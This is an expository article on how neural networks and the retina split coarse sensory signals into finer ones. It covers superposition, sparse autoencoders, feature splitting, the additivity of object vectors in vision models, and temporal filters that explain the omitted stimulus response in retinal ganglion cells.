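# Decomposing sensory signals into more specific signals in neural networks

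## What does it mean to break a signal into more specific signals?

A sensory signal is a quantity that varies with some condition in the world, such as the voltage of a light sensor, the brightness of a pixel or the firing rate of a nerve cell in the eye. Most such signals are coarse, meaning that they are active in several distinguishable situations and look the same in all of them. Decomposing a coarse signal means obtaining finer signals, each active in only some of those situations, that distinguish between them. Vision scientists, machine-learning researchers and interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained neural networks, have each worked out parts of this subject.

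A light sensor that outputs "off" whenever no light reaches it gives the same output whether the light went out 50 milliseconds ago, between 100 and 200 milliseconds ago, or yesterday. This is enough to control a night light. But if a shadow crosses two sensors a few centimetres apart and darkens both, both output "off", which doesn't show which went dark first. If the left sensor instead signals "went off 100 to 200 milliseconds ago" and the right one signals "went off within the last 100 milliseconds", a circuit can work out that the shadow moved from left to right, and roughly how fast. Each of these fixed intervals of delay is called a time window.

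Or take one dark pixel in a photograph of a dog. It could belong to the dog's nose, to a pupil, to a patch of black fur or to the shadow under a tuft of grass. Software that brightens underexposed pictures can treat all of these alike. Software that estimates which way the dog is facing cannot, because it needs the position of the nose relative to the eyes. (Strictly, the finer signal here is "dark and on a dog's nose", a conjunction of two features, since some dogs have pink noses.)

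In both examples, the coarse signal alone cannot distinguish the alternatives. An "off" signal is the same whatever the delay, and a brightness of 20 is the same on a nose or in a shadow. In probabilistic terms, the coarse signal is a mixture of these alternatives. We need the recent past to separate them for the light, and the surrounding pixels for the dog. Animals do much of this very early in sensory processing. Roska and Meister (2014) describe the retina as seemingly tailor-made for extracting many different features from a scene. In daylight, one kind of receptor, the cones, captures the image, and later circuits carry out the more specialised computations.

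### Layers, features and readouts

An artificial neural network is a program that learns its calculations from examples, and it works in stages called layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a layer as the map $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$, where $x$ is a list of numbers. To compute each entry of its output, the layer takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$. Training sets the weights $W$ and the biases $b$. A very common choice of $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. With a bias of −0.3, a ReLU unit outputs zero unless its weighted sum exceeds 0.3. The layer's output is called its activation vector for that input, and a neuron is one entry of this vector. Networks for images often compute a separate activation vector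 for each position, so the patch around the dog's nose has its own.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, for instance "dog fur at this position". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a number to each input, so that its value depends on the input and on nothing inside the network. How does a layer represent it? On the view that most of this research adopts, through a direction: a fixed list of numbers, as long as the activation vector, which the layer adds in when the feature is present. With feature values $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and directions $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the activation vector is

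$$h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_m a_m .$$

Only this last step is linear. Whether some pixels show a dog's nose is a nonlinear function of their brightness. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that features in general are nonlinear functions of the input. They also found the word "feature" hard to define. They considered three definitions and used the one that defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to.

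To get a feature's value back out, a later layer, or a researcher, can use a linear readout, a weighted sum of the entries of $h$. If the weights for feature $i$ form the list $b_i$, the readout returns

$$\langle b_i, h\rangle = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets mean "multiply entry by entry and add up". The readout is exact if $\langle b_i, a_i\rangle$ equals 1 and all the other products are 0. Otherwise other features leak into the reading, which is what the literature calls interference. The directions themselves need not be at right angles. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, and both readouts are still exact, because the "cat" readout is at right angles to the "happy" direction and the other way round. 

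### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some features have their own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is a coarse signal, covering cases that share nothing a person would name. Its value alone cannot distinguish a cat from a car, though the rest of the activation vector may.

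One explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored all five, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Levine calculates the interference between neighbouring directions, which are 72 degrees apart. If features 1 and 2 are both present, a readout along direction 1 returns 1.31 instead of 1. If only feature 1 is present, the readouts for its two neighbours return 0.31 instead of 0. A ReLU with a bias of −0.31 removes those false readings but also reduces the true one to 0.69.

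A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons each represent one feature, and the two feature directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere with each other.

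Training can also favour a less specific neuron. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for the first or second feature, two words always remain possible, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

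### Sparse autoencoders

Someone who opens up a trained network can record activation vectors, but the directions and the feature values are both unknown. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that estimates them together. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c .$$

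The columns of $D$ are the dictionary, a large set of learned directions of length 1. Each entry of $z$, together with its column, is a latent. Training adjusts $U$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

on average over a great many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes every active latent cost something, and $\lambda$ sets how much. Without it the problem would have no definite answer, because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in endlessly many ways. The penalty favours a rebuilding with few active latents, on the bet that the network itself has few features active at a time.

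Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, using 8 billion recorded vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and a larger dictionary tends to replace a general latent with several specific ones (feature splitting). The size is also not a count of the network's features. For example, Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which only about 12 million latents were ever active.

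### A kind of dog and a part of a dog

Something more specific than "dog" can be a kind of dog, such as a poodle, or a part of a dog, such as a nose, which is not itself a dog. In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987) separate the two relations by applying both to one subject. Saying that an oriole is a type of bird answers a different question from saying that it has wings. Winston and colleagues complain that psychological studies of how people judge categories had often included part-whole pairs among the examples.

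The kind-of relation is transitive. A poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal, so a poodle is a kind of mammal. The part-of relation is not always transitive. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, note that a feather is part of a wing, a wing is part of a bird, and a feather is also part of the bird. But few people would call a branch part of a forest, even though a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest.

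The difference affects which signals in a network should be active together. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) starts from the rule that a vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog", and describes an SAE whose breed latents can operate only when the corresponding general latent is active. For parts, whether the signals should be active together depends on what the "dog" signal means. A signal that means "this pixel belongs to a dog" should be active on every pixel of the nose, but one that means "this patch shows a whole dog" should be inactive on a close-up of the nose.

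Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, apply one rule to both relations, that an active specific concept implies an active general one. Their examples are that tennis is a sport and that a tennis racket is an aspect of tennis. They acknowledge that one can recognize a racket without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash. Similarly, one can recognize a wet black nose without knowing whether it belongs to a dog or a fox, so an active "dog nose" concept implies an active "dog" concept more reliably than an active "nose" concept does.

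A finer signal doesn't have to come later in the network. *Zoom In*, by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), examines a vision network in which the detector for a dog's head draws on earlier detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

### Few features or many?

In *Decomposing Activations into Features*, a survey of ways to find a layer's features, Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) illustrate decomposition with a picture of a dog. The activation vector in some layer might be a sum of "dog fur at this part of the picture", "patch of grassy texture in this position", "partial dog nose" and other features, some of which may make no sense to a human. The example is hypothetical; they did not measure it in a network.

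They then ask whether such sums draw on few features (at most as many as the layer has dimensions) or many (at least as many as it has dimensions). For example, six dog body parts, twenty breeds and nine positions in the picture make 1,080 combinations. A layer could give each combination its own direction, or it could use 35 features, one for each part, breed and position, and represent "poodle nose, upper left" as a sum of three.

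The number of features affects the choice of method. If there are few, researchers can look for them with standard matrix factorisation. Hänni and colleagues describe a study that factored 640,000 activation vectors of length 256 from the chess program AlphaZero into 36 features, at least some of which people could interpret. If there are many, the natural tool is an SAE. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested one on artificial vectors built from known directions, and with well-chosen settings it recovered those directions closely. The survey calls the results on real networks mixed, and there nobody knows the right answer. It proposes some checks, such as training the SAE twice to see whether the same features come out, or retraining one layer from scratch to see which method finds the same features again.

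A layer could hold all 1,080 dog signals, provided that few of them occur together. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most $k$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to read out $m$ features linearly. Doubling the number of stored features adds only a fixed number of neurons, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the number of neurons needed. It is harder to say whether trained layers hold so many signals. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which single neurons of language models responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated word sequences. The experimenters interpreted this as superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons.

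## In what sense is a coarse signal a mixture of finer ones?

A dark pixel can belong to a nose, a pupil or a patch of fur, but only to one of them at a time. A picture of a dog on a lawn contains fur and grass together. People call both mixtures, although they combine their parts by different arithmetic. A signal such as "red triangle" combines its parts in a third way, because it needs two conditions at once.

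### Alternatives, sums and conjunctions

Write $1_A$ for the indicator of a condition $A$, a signal that is 1 when $A$ holds and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose that the conditions $B_1, \dots, B_n$ partition the cases of $A$, so that whenever $A$ holds, exactly one $B_i$ holds too. Then

$$1_A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} 1_{A \wedge B_i},$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". If $A$ is "dark", the $B_i$ could be "on a nose", "on a pupil", "on black fur" and "anywhere else". For any one dark pixel, a single term on the right is 1 and the others are 0. The identity fails if the conditions overlap or leave a gap. Add "in shadow" to the list, and black fur in shadow counts twice. Leave out "anywhere else", and a dark car tyre gives 1 on the left and 0 on the right.

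A sum of things present together has no such restriction. A microphone at a party records the sum of the pressure waves from everyone talking. Similarly, fur, grass and part of a nose can all contribute at once to the activation vector $h = z_1 a_1 + \dots + z_m a_m$.

For on-off signals, a conjunction is a product: $1_{\text{red} \wedge \text{triangle}} = 1_{\text{red}} \cdot 1_{\text{triangle}}$. A ReLU unit can compute this with a suitable bias. Every term on the right of the partition identity is also a conjunction ("dark and on a nose"), so a network has to combine a coarse signal with another signal to split it into alternatives.

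*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives similar definitions for features that take up several dimensions of an activation vector. Such a feature is a mixture if a suitable rotation and shift splits it into parts that are never active together, and separable if it can be split this way into parts that vary independently. A feature for a dog's breed could be a mixture, and one for a place's latitude and longitude could be separable.

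### What "off" predicts

Suppose that a light sensor has reported "off" 100 times. Sunset caused 60 of these events, passing shadows 30 and power cuts 10. After a sunset the darkness always lasts at least an hour, after a shadow it never does, and after a power cut it does half the time. Someone who knows only that the sensor reports "off" should put the chance of an hour's darkness at

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.65 .$$

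If we move the sensor next to a busy footpath, where 10 of 100 events are sunsets, 80 are shadows and 10 are power cuts, the same sum gives 0.15. The sensor and the three kinds of event haven't changed, but a circuit that switches on a lamp whenever it receives "off" is now usually wrong, though it was usually right in the old place. What "off" implies about the next hour depends on the proportions of its causes.

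A "sunset" signal would predict an hour of darkness with certainty in both places. But a finer signal can still be coarse. The 0.5 for the "power cut" signal is presumably an average over blown fuses and grid failures, so it too could change from one building to the next.

The same weighting applies to activation vectors. The average vector over all cases of $A$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid A] = \sum_i P(B_i \mid A)\, \mathbb{E}[h \mid A \wedge B_i] .$$

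A researcher who looks for a "dog" direction by averaging over pictures of dogs will therefore get one that leans towards poodles if many of the pictures show poodles.

### Where the missing information comes from

Entropy measures how much uncertainty about the finer signal remains when the coarse signal is "off". With proportions $p_i$, it is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, or 1.30 bits for the sensor in its first position and 0.92 bits beside the footpath. This is the conditional entropy $H(\text{fine} \mid \text{coarse})$ for these events. Adding layers that process only the coarse signal, or training them longer, cannot reduce it, because any function they apply to "off" gives the same result for all 100 events.

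The missing bits have to come from another input, such as a second sensor a few metres away. Sunsets and power cuts would darken both sensors, but a passing shadow would darken only one at a time. The second sensor therefore separates shadows from sunsets and power cuts, which supplies 0.88 of the 1.30 bits. The other 0.41 bits separate sunsets from power cuts, and a clock could supply most of them. Even without the clock, the prediction now varies less between positions. If both sensors are dark, the chance of an hour's darkness is 65/70 (0.93) in the first position and 15/20 (0.75) beside the footpath.

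This assumes that the coarse signal has the same value in all its cases. A real sensor might output 0.1 volts in a shadow and 0 volts in a power cut. The voltage then already distinguishes the two, even if the circuit behind it only checks whether the voltage is below 0.5.

Could a single neuron do the same for dog heads and car fronts? In an online discussion of superposition, one participant argued that a network with one feature for both would be treating them as the same thing. Another answered with a construction. Let $X$ be some measurement of the dog head and $Y$ some measurement of the car front, each varying around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that every picture shows one or the other but never both. The neuron stores

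$$Z = X + \mu \ \text{ for a dog head}, \qquad Z = Y - \mu \ \text{ for a car front},$$

with a large $\mu$, such as 10. Positive values now mean dog heads and negative values mean car fronts, and a mistake would take a measurement ten standard deviations from the average. The next layer needs only two units to separate them. $\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)$ is $X + 10$ for dog heads and 0 for car fronts, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(-Z)$ is 0 for dog heads and $10 - Y$ for car fronts. This doesn't contradict the entropy argument, because $Z$ contained the missing bit all along, in its sign.

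The construction fails when the input shows a dog looking out of a car. If the two codes add, the offsets cancel and $Z = X + Y$, which is close to 0 and falls in neither range. The first participant had similarly objected that such a network would fail on more general data. Nobody in the discussion could name a network in practical use that stores features this way.

### Composition and superposition

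Whether finer signals exclude each other also affects how many of them fit into a layer. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains this with toy codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural coding. The neurons are either on or off. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 coloured shapes to represent.

A local code uses 16 neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape. Adding up the four red neurons gives "red", which is the partition identity again, but Olah would not say that this layer has a "red" feature. If a linear probe (a linear readout trained on labelled examples) finds "red", the information is there, but the network may still represent only red circles, red squares and so on. The local code takes many neurons but is flexible. It can represent a red circle and a blue square together, and a later neuron can select black circles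 and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles.

A compositional code needs only eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a red circle activates two of them. A single weighted sum can no longer select black circles and white triangles without also selecting black triangles or white circles. With weights $b$ and $w$ for black and white, $c$ and $t$ for circle and triangle, and a threshold $\theta$, this selection would require $b + c > \theta$ and $w + t > \theta$, but also $b + t \le \theta$ and $w + c \le \theta$. Adding the first two inequalities gives $b + c + w + t > 2\theta$, while adding the last two gives $b + c + w + t \le 2\theta$, a contradiction.

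Four on-off neurons have $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns, so a dense code can give each coloured shape its own pattern. With this code, a linear probe can't detect most of the colours and shapes, and the neurons can't represent two objects at once.

Olah sees superposition and composition as two strategies that compete for the same space, rather than arranging these codes on a scale from "local" to "distributed". In composition, features combine freely to describe an object. A group of $m$ on-off neurons has $2^m$ possible patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $n$ can be at most $m$. If only one item is ever present, the same neurons can store $2^m$ items, though reading them out takes a nonlinear step. For example, ten neurons can hold ten freely combinable features, or 1,024 items that occur one at a time.

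Real features usually fall somewhere in between. Most combinations never occur, so the patterns they would have used are free for other features. Thorpe also describes an intermediate code, in which neurons A and B together represent "green" and neurons D and E together represent "square". The colours share one group of neurons and the shapes share another. For the dog, this suggests that twenty breeds can share a few dimensions because a dog normally has one breed, but that fur, grass and nose would interfere more if they shared dimensions because they often appear together. This fits the bound Garg and colleagues proved.

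### Alternatives or a continuous space?

When a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one latent with several, the new latents could be alternatives to each other, or they could combine, as red, green and blue light blend to give a continuous range of colours. A reader raised this question in a comment on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024) and proposed counting how often the new latents are active together. They span a subspace if this happens often, but if it is rare, they are variations on one concept and the old latent was a coarse version of them all.

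The number of tokens (words or pieces of words) on which two latents are both active needs a comparison with chance. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 1% of tokens will coincide on about one token in 10,000, or roughly 205 times in a sample of 2,048,000 tokens. A count far below 205 suggests that the latents are alternatives, and a count far above it suggests that they blend.

The same reader suggested the days of the week as a test case. Bussmann and Leask had trained dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of the language model GPT-2 small. A follow-up post, *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream SAEs* (2024), reports that the smallest dictionary has a single weekday latent, active on all seven days. Its direction lies near the mean of the directions for the individual days, as the averaging formula above would suggest. The largest dictionary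 has ten weekday latents, of which seven are each active on one day and three are active on every day. The reader had predicted that the weekday latent would split into three, enough to span a plane, before it split into seven, but the post doesn't report such a stage.

*Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) counted on a large scale how often latents are active together in GPT-2 small and the larger Gemma 2 2B. Most latents were independent of each other, but a small fraction formed clusters that were active together more often than chance would predict. These clusters became fewer and smaller as the dictionaries grew. One cluster, in the first layer of GPT-2 small, contains eight weekday latents. Seven are specific to one day each. The eighth looks like another "Tuesday" latent when examined alone, but it is active alongside the latent for any day whose token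 has no space in front of it. So the days are alternatives in this cluster, and the dictionary adds the missing space to them as a separate property.

A cluster in Gemma 2 2B behaves more like the coloured lights. It has one latent for "some of" and one for "all of", and both are active on "most of". As the text moves from "many of" to "almost all of", the "some of" latent weakens and the "all of" latent strengthens. Latents can also be active together because the text is ambiguous. Clarke and colleagues found that several latents for different uses of "how" were active on phrases such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement.

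Rare co-occurrence is weaker evidence than it seems that latents represent alternatives, because the sparsity penalty can produce it. Engels and colleagues consider a feature that varies continuously over a plane. Two latents could reconstruct it, but both would have to be active at once, which the penalty discourages. Training is likely to produce many latents pointing in different directions across the plane, with few active at a time, so they look like alternatives. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues more generally that if a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to be active together, accurate reconstruction requires splitting the feature.

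The weekdays may be a signal that isn't a mixture of finer ones. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small arranges them in order around a circle, so they share a plane even though they are mutually exclusive. To test whether a feature is a mixture, they look for a linear readout, plus a constant, that is close to zero in as many cases as possible while the feature is active. If seven equally common dog breeds each had their own dimension, the readout for "poodle" would be zero in 6 of 7 cases. If the seven were instead evenly spaced on a circle, a readout could be zero for at most 2 of them, because it is zero along a straight line and a line crosses a circle at most twice. The actual weekday vectors scored lower on this test than typical clusters of latents, and their two coordinates were also less independent.

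So frequent co-occurrence is fairly good evidence that latents blend or combine, while rare co-occurrence could mean either that they are alternatives to each other or that they finely divide a continuum. Experiments that change one latent at a time could help tell these cases apart, but Shi and colleagues found no study establishing that the split latents they discuss have distinct causal roles.

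Not every latent in a larger dictionary descends from a single coarse latent. Bussmann and Leask treated two latents as related if the cosine of the angle between their directions was above 0.7. By that standard, about 35% of the latents in larger dictionaries were unrelated to any latent in the smaller one. For example, a latent for "make sure" had a cosine of only 0.35 with its nearest counterpart. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) also reports latents that had split from several coarse latents. These look like conjunctions. A "red triangle" latent, for instance, would be related to both "red" and "triangle".

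### Do things present together add up?

If an activation vector is a sum of features, the vector for a picture of two objects should be close to the sum of the vectors for each object alone. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested this in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), using the vision network ViT-B/16. They compared the vector for a generated picture of an elephant with a pink ball to the sum of the vectors for generated pictures of each alone. They did the same with photographs of a dog, a cat and both animals together. In both cases the sum was close to the vector for the joint picture, and ten further examples supported the finding ($p < 10^{-5}$). There was no such effect on the raw pixels ($p \approx 0.88$), which makes sense, since adding two photographs pixel by pixel gives a double exposure.

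Ten examples is a small sample, and the baseline is easy to beat. Klindt and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their baseline was the similarity between the vectors for the two separate pictures. Suppose the network ignored the cat and gave the joint picture the same vector as the dog alone. If the dog and cat vectors have length 1 and cosine $c$, the joint vector has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with their sum. For $c = 0.2$ this is 0.77, far above the baseline of 0.2, even though the network has not added the two vectors. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it cannot distinguish a sum from an average.

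Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran a similar test on 300,000 pictures they made by pasting objects onto backgrounds. Among networks of the same design, the average similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, which both learned to match images with captions, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learned from images alone. A network that ignored the background would score 0.71 if $c$ were 0 and 0.87 if $c$ were 0.5, so CLIP's score is hard to interpret without knowing $c$. Another experiment is more convincing. As they averaged one object's vectors over more backgrounds, the average moved closer to the vector for the object's name and further from the vectors for the names of backgrounds, so the background had contributed something that averaging could remove.

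The best evidence comes from *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, in which Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied scenes with two objects. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contain it, then tried to rebuild each scene's vector as a sum of two object vectors. For the image side of CLIP, the sums accounted for 75% of the variance between scenes, or 84% with separate vectors for each position. An untrained network of the same design reached 47% and 53%, so a good part of the additivity is present without any learning. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, the result nearly always behaved like the vector of the scene with the second object in place of the first.

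Adding vectors doesn't record how the things they represent are related, though. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector, whose sum is the same whichever animal is sitting on the other. A network can preserve this information by applying a different matrix to the vector in each position before adding, so that it stores $Ax + By$ instead of $x + y$. A sparse autoencoder would then probably find two "duck" latents, one for each position. These would be finer signals than "duck", but a researcher who didn't know about the matrices might take them for unrelated features.

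Colours and shapes have the same problem. The vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" add up to the same total whether the triangle is blue and the square red or the other way round. CLIP's vectors do contain information about which colour goes with which shape. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the parts that stand for single colours and shapes, the accuracy of linear probes for those properties fell from 94% to 5%, but the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. However, they could not find a simple rule by which CLIP builds these object vectors. Small networks they trained to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of colours and shapes did badly on combinations missing from their training data.

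Uselis and colleagues then trained their own models on artificial scenes. When the training data covered enough of the possible objects (about half when there were 400, about 30% when there were 2,500 or more), the models also recognized combinations they had never seen. A plain sum of colour and shape vectors could not reproduce how these models represented whole objects. Adding a term that multiplies the vectors entry by entry gave a much closer fit.

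## How can a light-off signal be divided by when it happened?

To work out when a light went out, a circuit must retain the sensor's earlier readings and use them along with the current one. Software can store the earlier readings in a list, but nerve cells must rely on slow responses and on connections that change with use.

### Marking drops and delaying the marks

Suppose the sensor gives a brightness reading $s_t$ every 10 milliseconds. A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{t-1} - s_t - \theta)$ is positive only if the brightness fell by more than $\theta$ in one step. To simplify the arithmetic, let $d_t$ be 1 at such a step and 0 at all others. A shadow or a power cut produces a single 1, but a sunset produces none because the light fades too slowly.

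The circuit then keeps delayed copies of this signal, $d_{t-1}$, $d_{t-2}$ and so on, and adds them up in groups of ten:

$$W_1 = \sum_{k=0}^{9} d_{t-k}, \qquad W_2 = \sum_{k=10}^{19} d_{t-k}, \qquad W_3 = \sum_{k=20}^{29} d_{t-k} .$$

$W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ indicate whether the light dropped 0–100, 100–200 or 200–300 milliseconds ago. If the light dropped 140 milliseconds ago, $W_2$ is 1 and the others are 0. Sixty milliseconds later, $W_2$ returns to 0 and $W_3$ becomes 1.

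"The light dropped within the last 300 milliseconds" is the sum $W_1 + W_2 + W_3$, which is the partition identity with delays as the alternatives. This holds if the light dropped only once in that time. If a flickering lamp dropped 50 and 250 milliseconds ago, the sum is 2, though a later unit can cap it at 1 by computing $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The sum also differs from "off", because it stays at 1 if the light comes straight back on and is 0 if the light went out yesterday. To split "off", the circuit has to combine each window with "still dark" and add a remainder for drops more than 300 milliseconds ago.

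Equal weights discard the timing again, but other weights make use of it. A weighted sum of delayed copies is called a temporal filter. With at most one drop per window, a ReLU unit can respond to quite particular timings:

| Weights on $W_1, W_2, W_3$ | Bias | The output is positive if the light dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | at any time in the last 300 ms |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 100–200 ms ago |
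| −1, 1, 0 | 0 | 100–200 ms ago and not since |
| 1, 0, 1 | −1 | in the last 100 ms and also 200–300 ms ago |

The unit with weights 1, 0, 1 is a crude detector for a lamp that flickers five times a second. It responds to any two drops between about 100 and 300 milliseconds apart, as long as they fall into the right windows.

### ON and OFF cells

The retina also separates drops in brightness from rises. Its bipolar cells, which carry signals from the receptors towards the output, include ON cells that respond when the light gets brighter and OFF cells that respond when it gets darker. *A Bioinspired Retinal Neural Network for Accurately Extracting Small-Target Motion Information* (2021) models this split with a half-wave rectifier. For a change $x$, the ON channel receives positive changes as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the OFF channel receives negative changes with their sign reversed, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

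Nerve cells can produce delays with leaky integrators, units whose output moves gradually towards their input. In a chain of these, each stage responds later and more smoothly than the one before. The model in *A Bioinspired Retinal Neural Network* subtracts the output of a later stage from that of an earlier one. Doing this at different points along the chain produces fast versions of the ON and OFF signals and slower, weaker ones.

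Ganglion cells send the retina's output to the brain. McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, recorded tiger salamander ganglion cells responding to photographs that jittered the way an image does when the eye moves. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in the picture, to predict the cells' firing. Networks with three layers predicted it almost as well as the cells' own variability between repeated showings allowed. Models with a single filter did much worse.

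Each filter in the first layer covers the last 400 milliseconds. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) analyses a version in which each filter has 15 × 15 × 40 weights, so it weights 40 delayed copies of the brightness at each of 225 positions. The network weights the copies before applying the ReLU, whereas the construction above marks the drop first, but the effect is similar. A filter with negative weights for the last 50 milliseconds and positive weights for the 50 before that gives a positive output when the brightness has just dropped.

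### The burst after a missing flash

If a lamp flashes regularly, some ganglion cells give a small response to each flash. When a flash fails to come, they fire a large burst, which researchers call the omitted stimulus response. At 6 to 12 flashes per second, the delay between the last flash and the peak of the burst increases by the same amount as the time between flashes, so the burst peaks at a constant delay after the missing flash was due. Darkness between flashes and darkness in place of a flash look the same at any one moment, so the cell's response must depend on the timing of the earlier flashes.

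The network reproduced this burst although it had been trained only on natural scenes. To find which filters were responsible, Tanaka and colleagues calculated how much each of the 10,368 units in the first layer (eight filters at 36 × 36 positions) contributed to the output, using a method whose contributions add up exactly to the response. Because the flashes filled the whole field of view, every position received the same input, so they could sum over positions to get one contribution per filter. Three filters mattered, one OFF and two ON. When they rebuilt the model with only these three, it still produced a burst whose peak moved with the flash rate.

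The OFF filter accounts for the small responses to the individual flashes, and the two ON filters account for the burst. One ON filter has a late peak and a short tail, so only the last flash affects it. By itself, it would produce a burst at a fixed delay after the last flash, whatever the period. The other has an earlier peak and a long tail that covers several flashes. It contributes more when the flashes come quickly, because more of them fall within the tail.

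We can see how this moves the peak by approximating each contribution near its maximum by a parabola. If the early contribution has height $A$ and peaks at $t_1$, and the late one has height $B$, the same width and a peak at $t_2$, their sum is

$$A\left(1 - \frac{(t-t_1)^2}{w^2}\right) + B\left(1 - \frac{(t-t_2)^2}{w^2}\right), \quad \text{with its peak at} \quad t = \frac{A t_1 + B t_2}{A + B} .$$

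Suppose $t_1$ is 100 milliseconds and $t_2$ is 200. If the heights $A$ and $B$ are equal, the burst peaks at 150 milliseconds, and if $A$ falls to a quarter of $B$, it peaks at 180. With a single filter, a change in height would change the burst's size but not its timing. Under the approximation, the peak always lies between $t_1$ and $t_2$, so the two contributions must peak at least 83 milliseconds apart for the burst to follow the period from 12 flashes per second to 6.

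Tanaka and colleagues showed that the peak of the burst in their model shifts across the frequency range, whereas only the start of the burst moved in an earlier model with one ON and one OFF pathway. They gave no numerical comparison with real cells. *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from largely the same group, plotted the delay of the burst against the flash period for a population of model cells. The slopes centred near 1, the value at which the burst keeps a constant delay after the missing flash.

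They also changed the list of important filters to two OFF types and one ON type. The burst came from the ON type and one of the OFF types. The ratio between two contributions with different timing still set the peak, and this principle looks more secure than the exact number of ON and OFF filters. The training data also mattered. A network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on white noise (random flickering squares) had no such ON filter and no burst.

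### A synapse that keeps track of the flash rate

In this account the filters are fixed, and the flash rate only changes how strongly they respond. Experiments on mice point to a different mechanism. Ebert, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal pattern recognition in retinal ganglion cells*, showed mouse retinas trains of 12 dark flashes at rates of 6 to 16 per second. Of 143 ON ganglion cells that fired after the train ended, 40 shifted their timing with the period between flashes. In 12 of these, the team used strychnine to block inhibition from glycine-releasing amacrine cells. These cells still fired a burst, but the slope of its delay against the period fell from 1.13 to 0.07, so the burst came at nearly the same time after the last flash at every rate.

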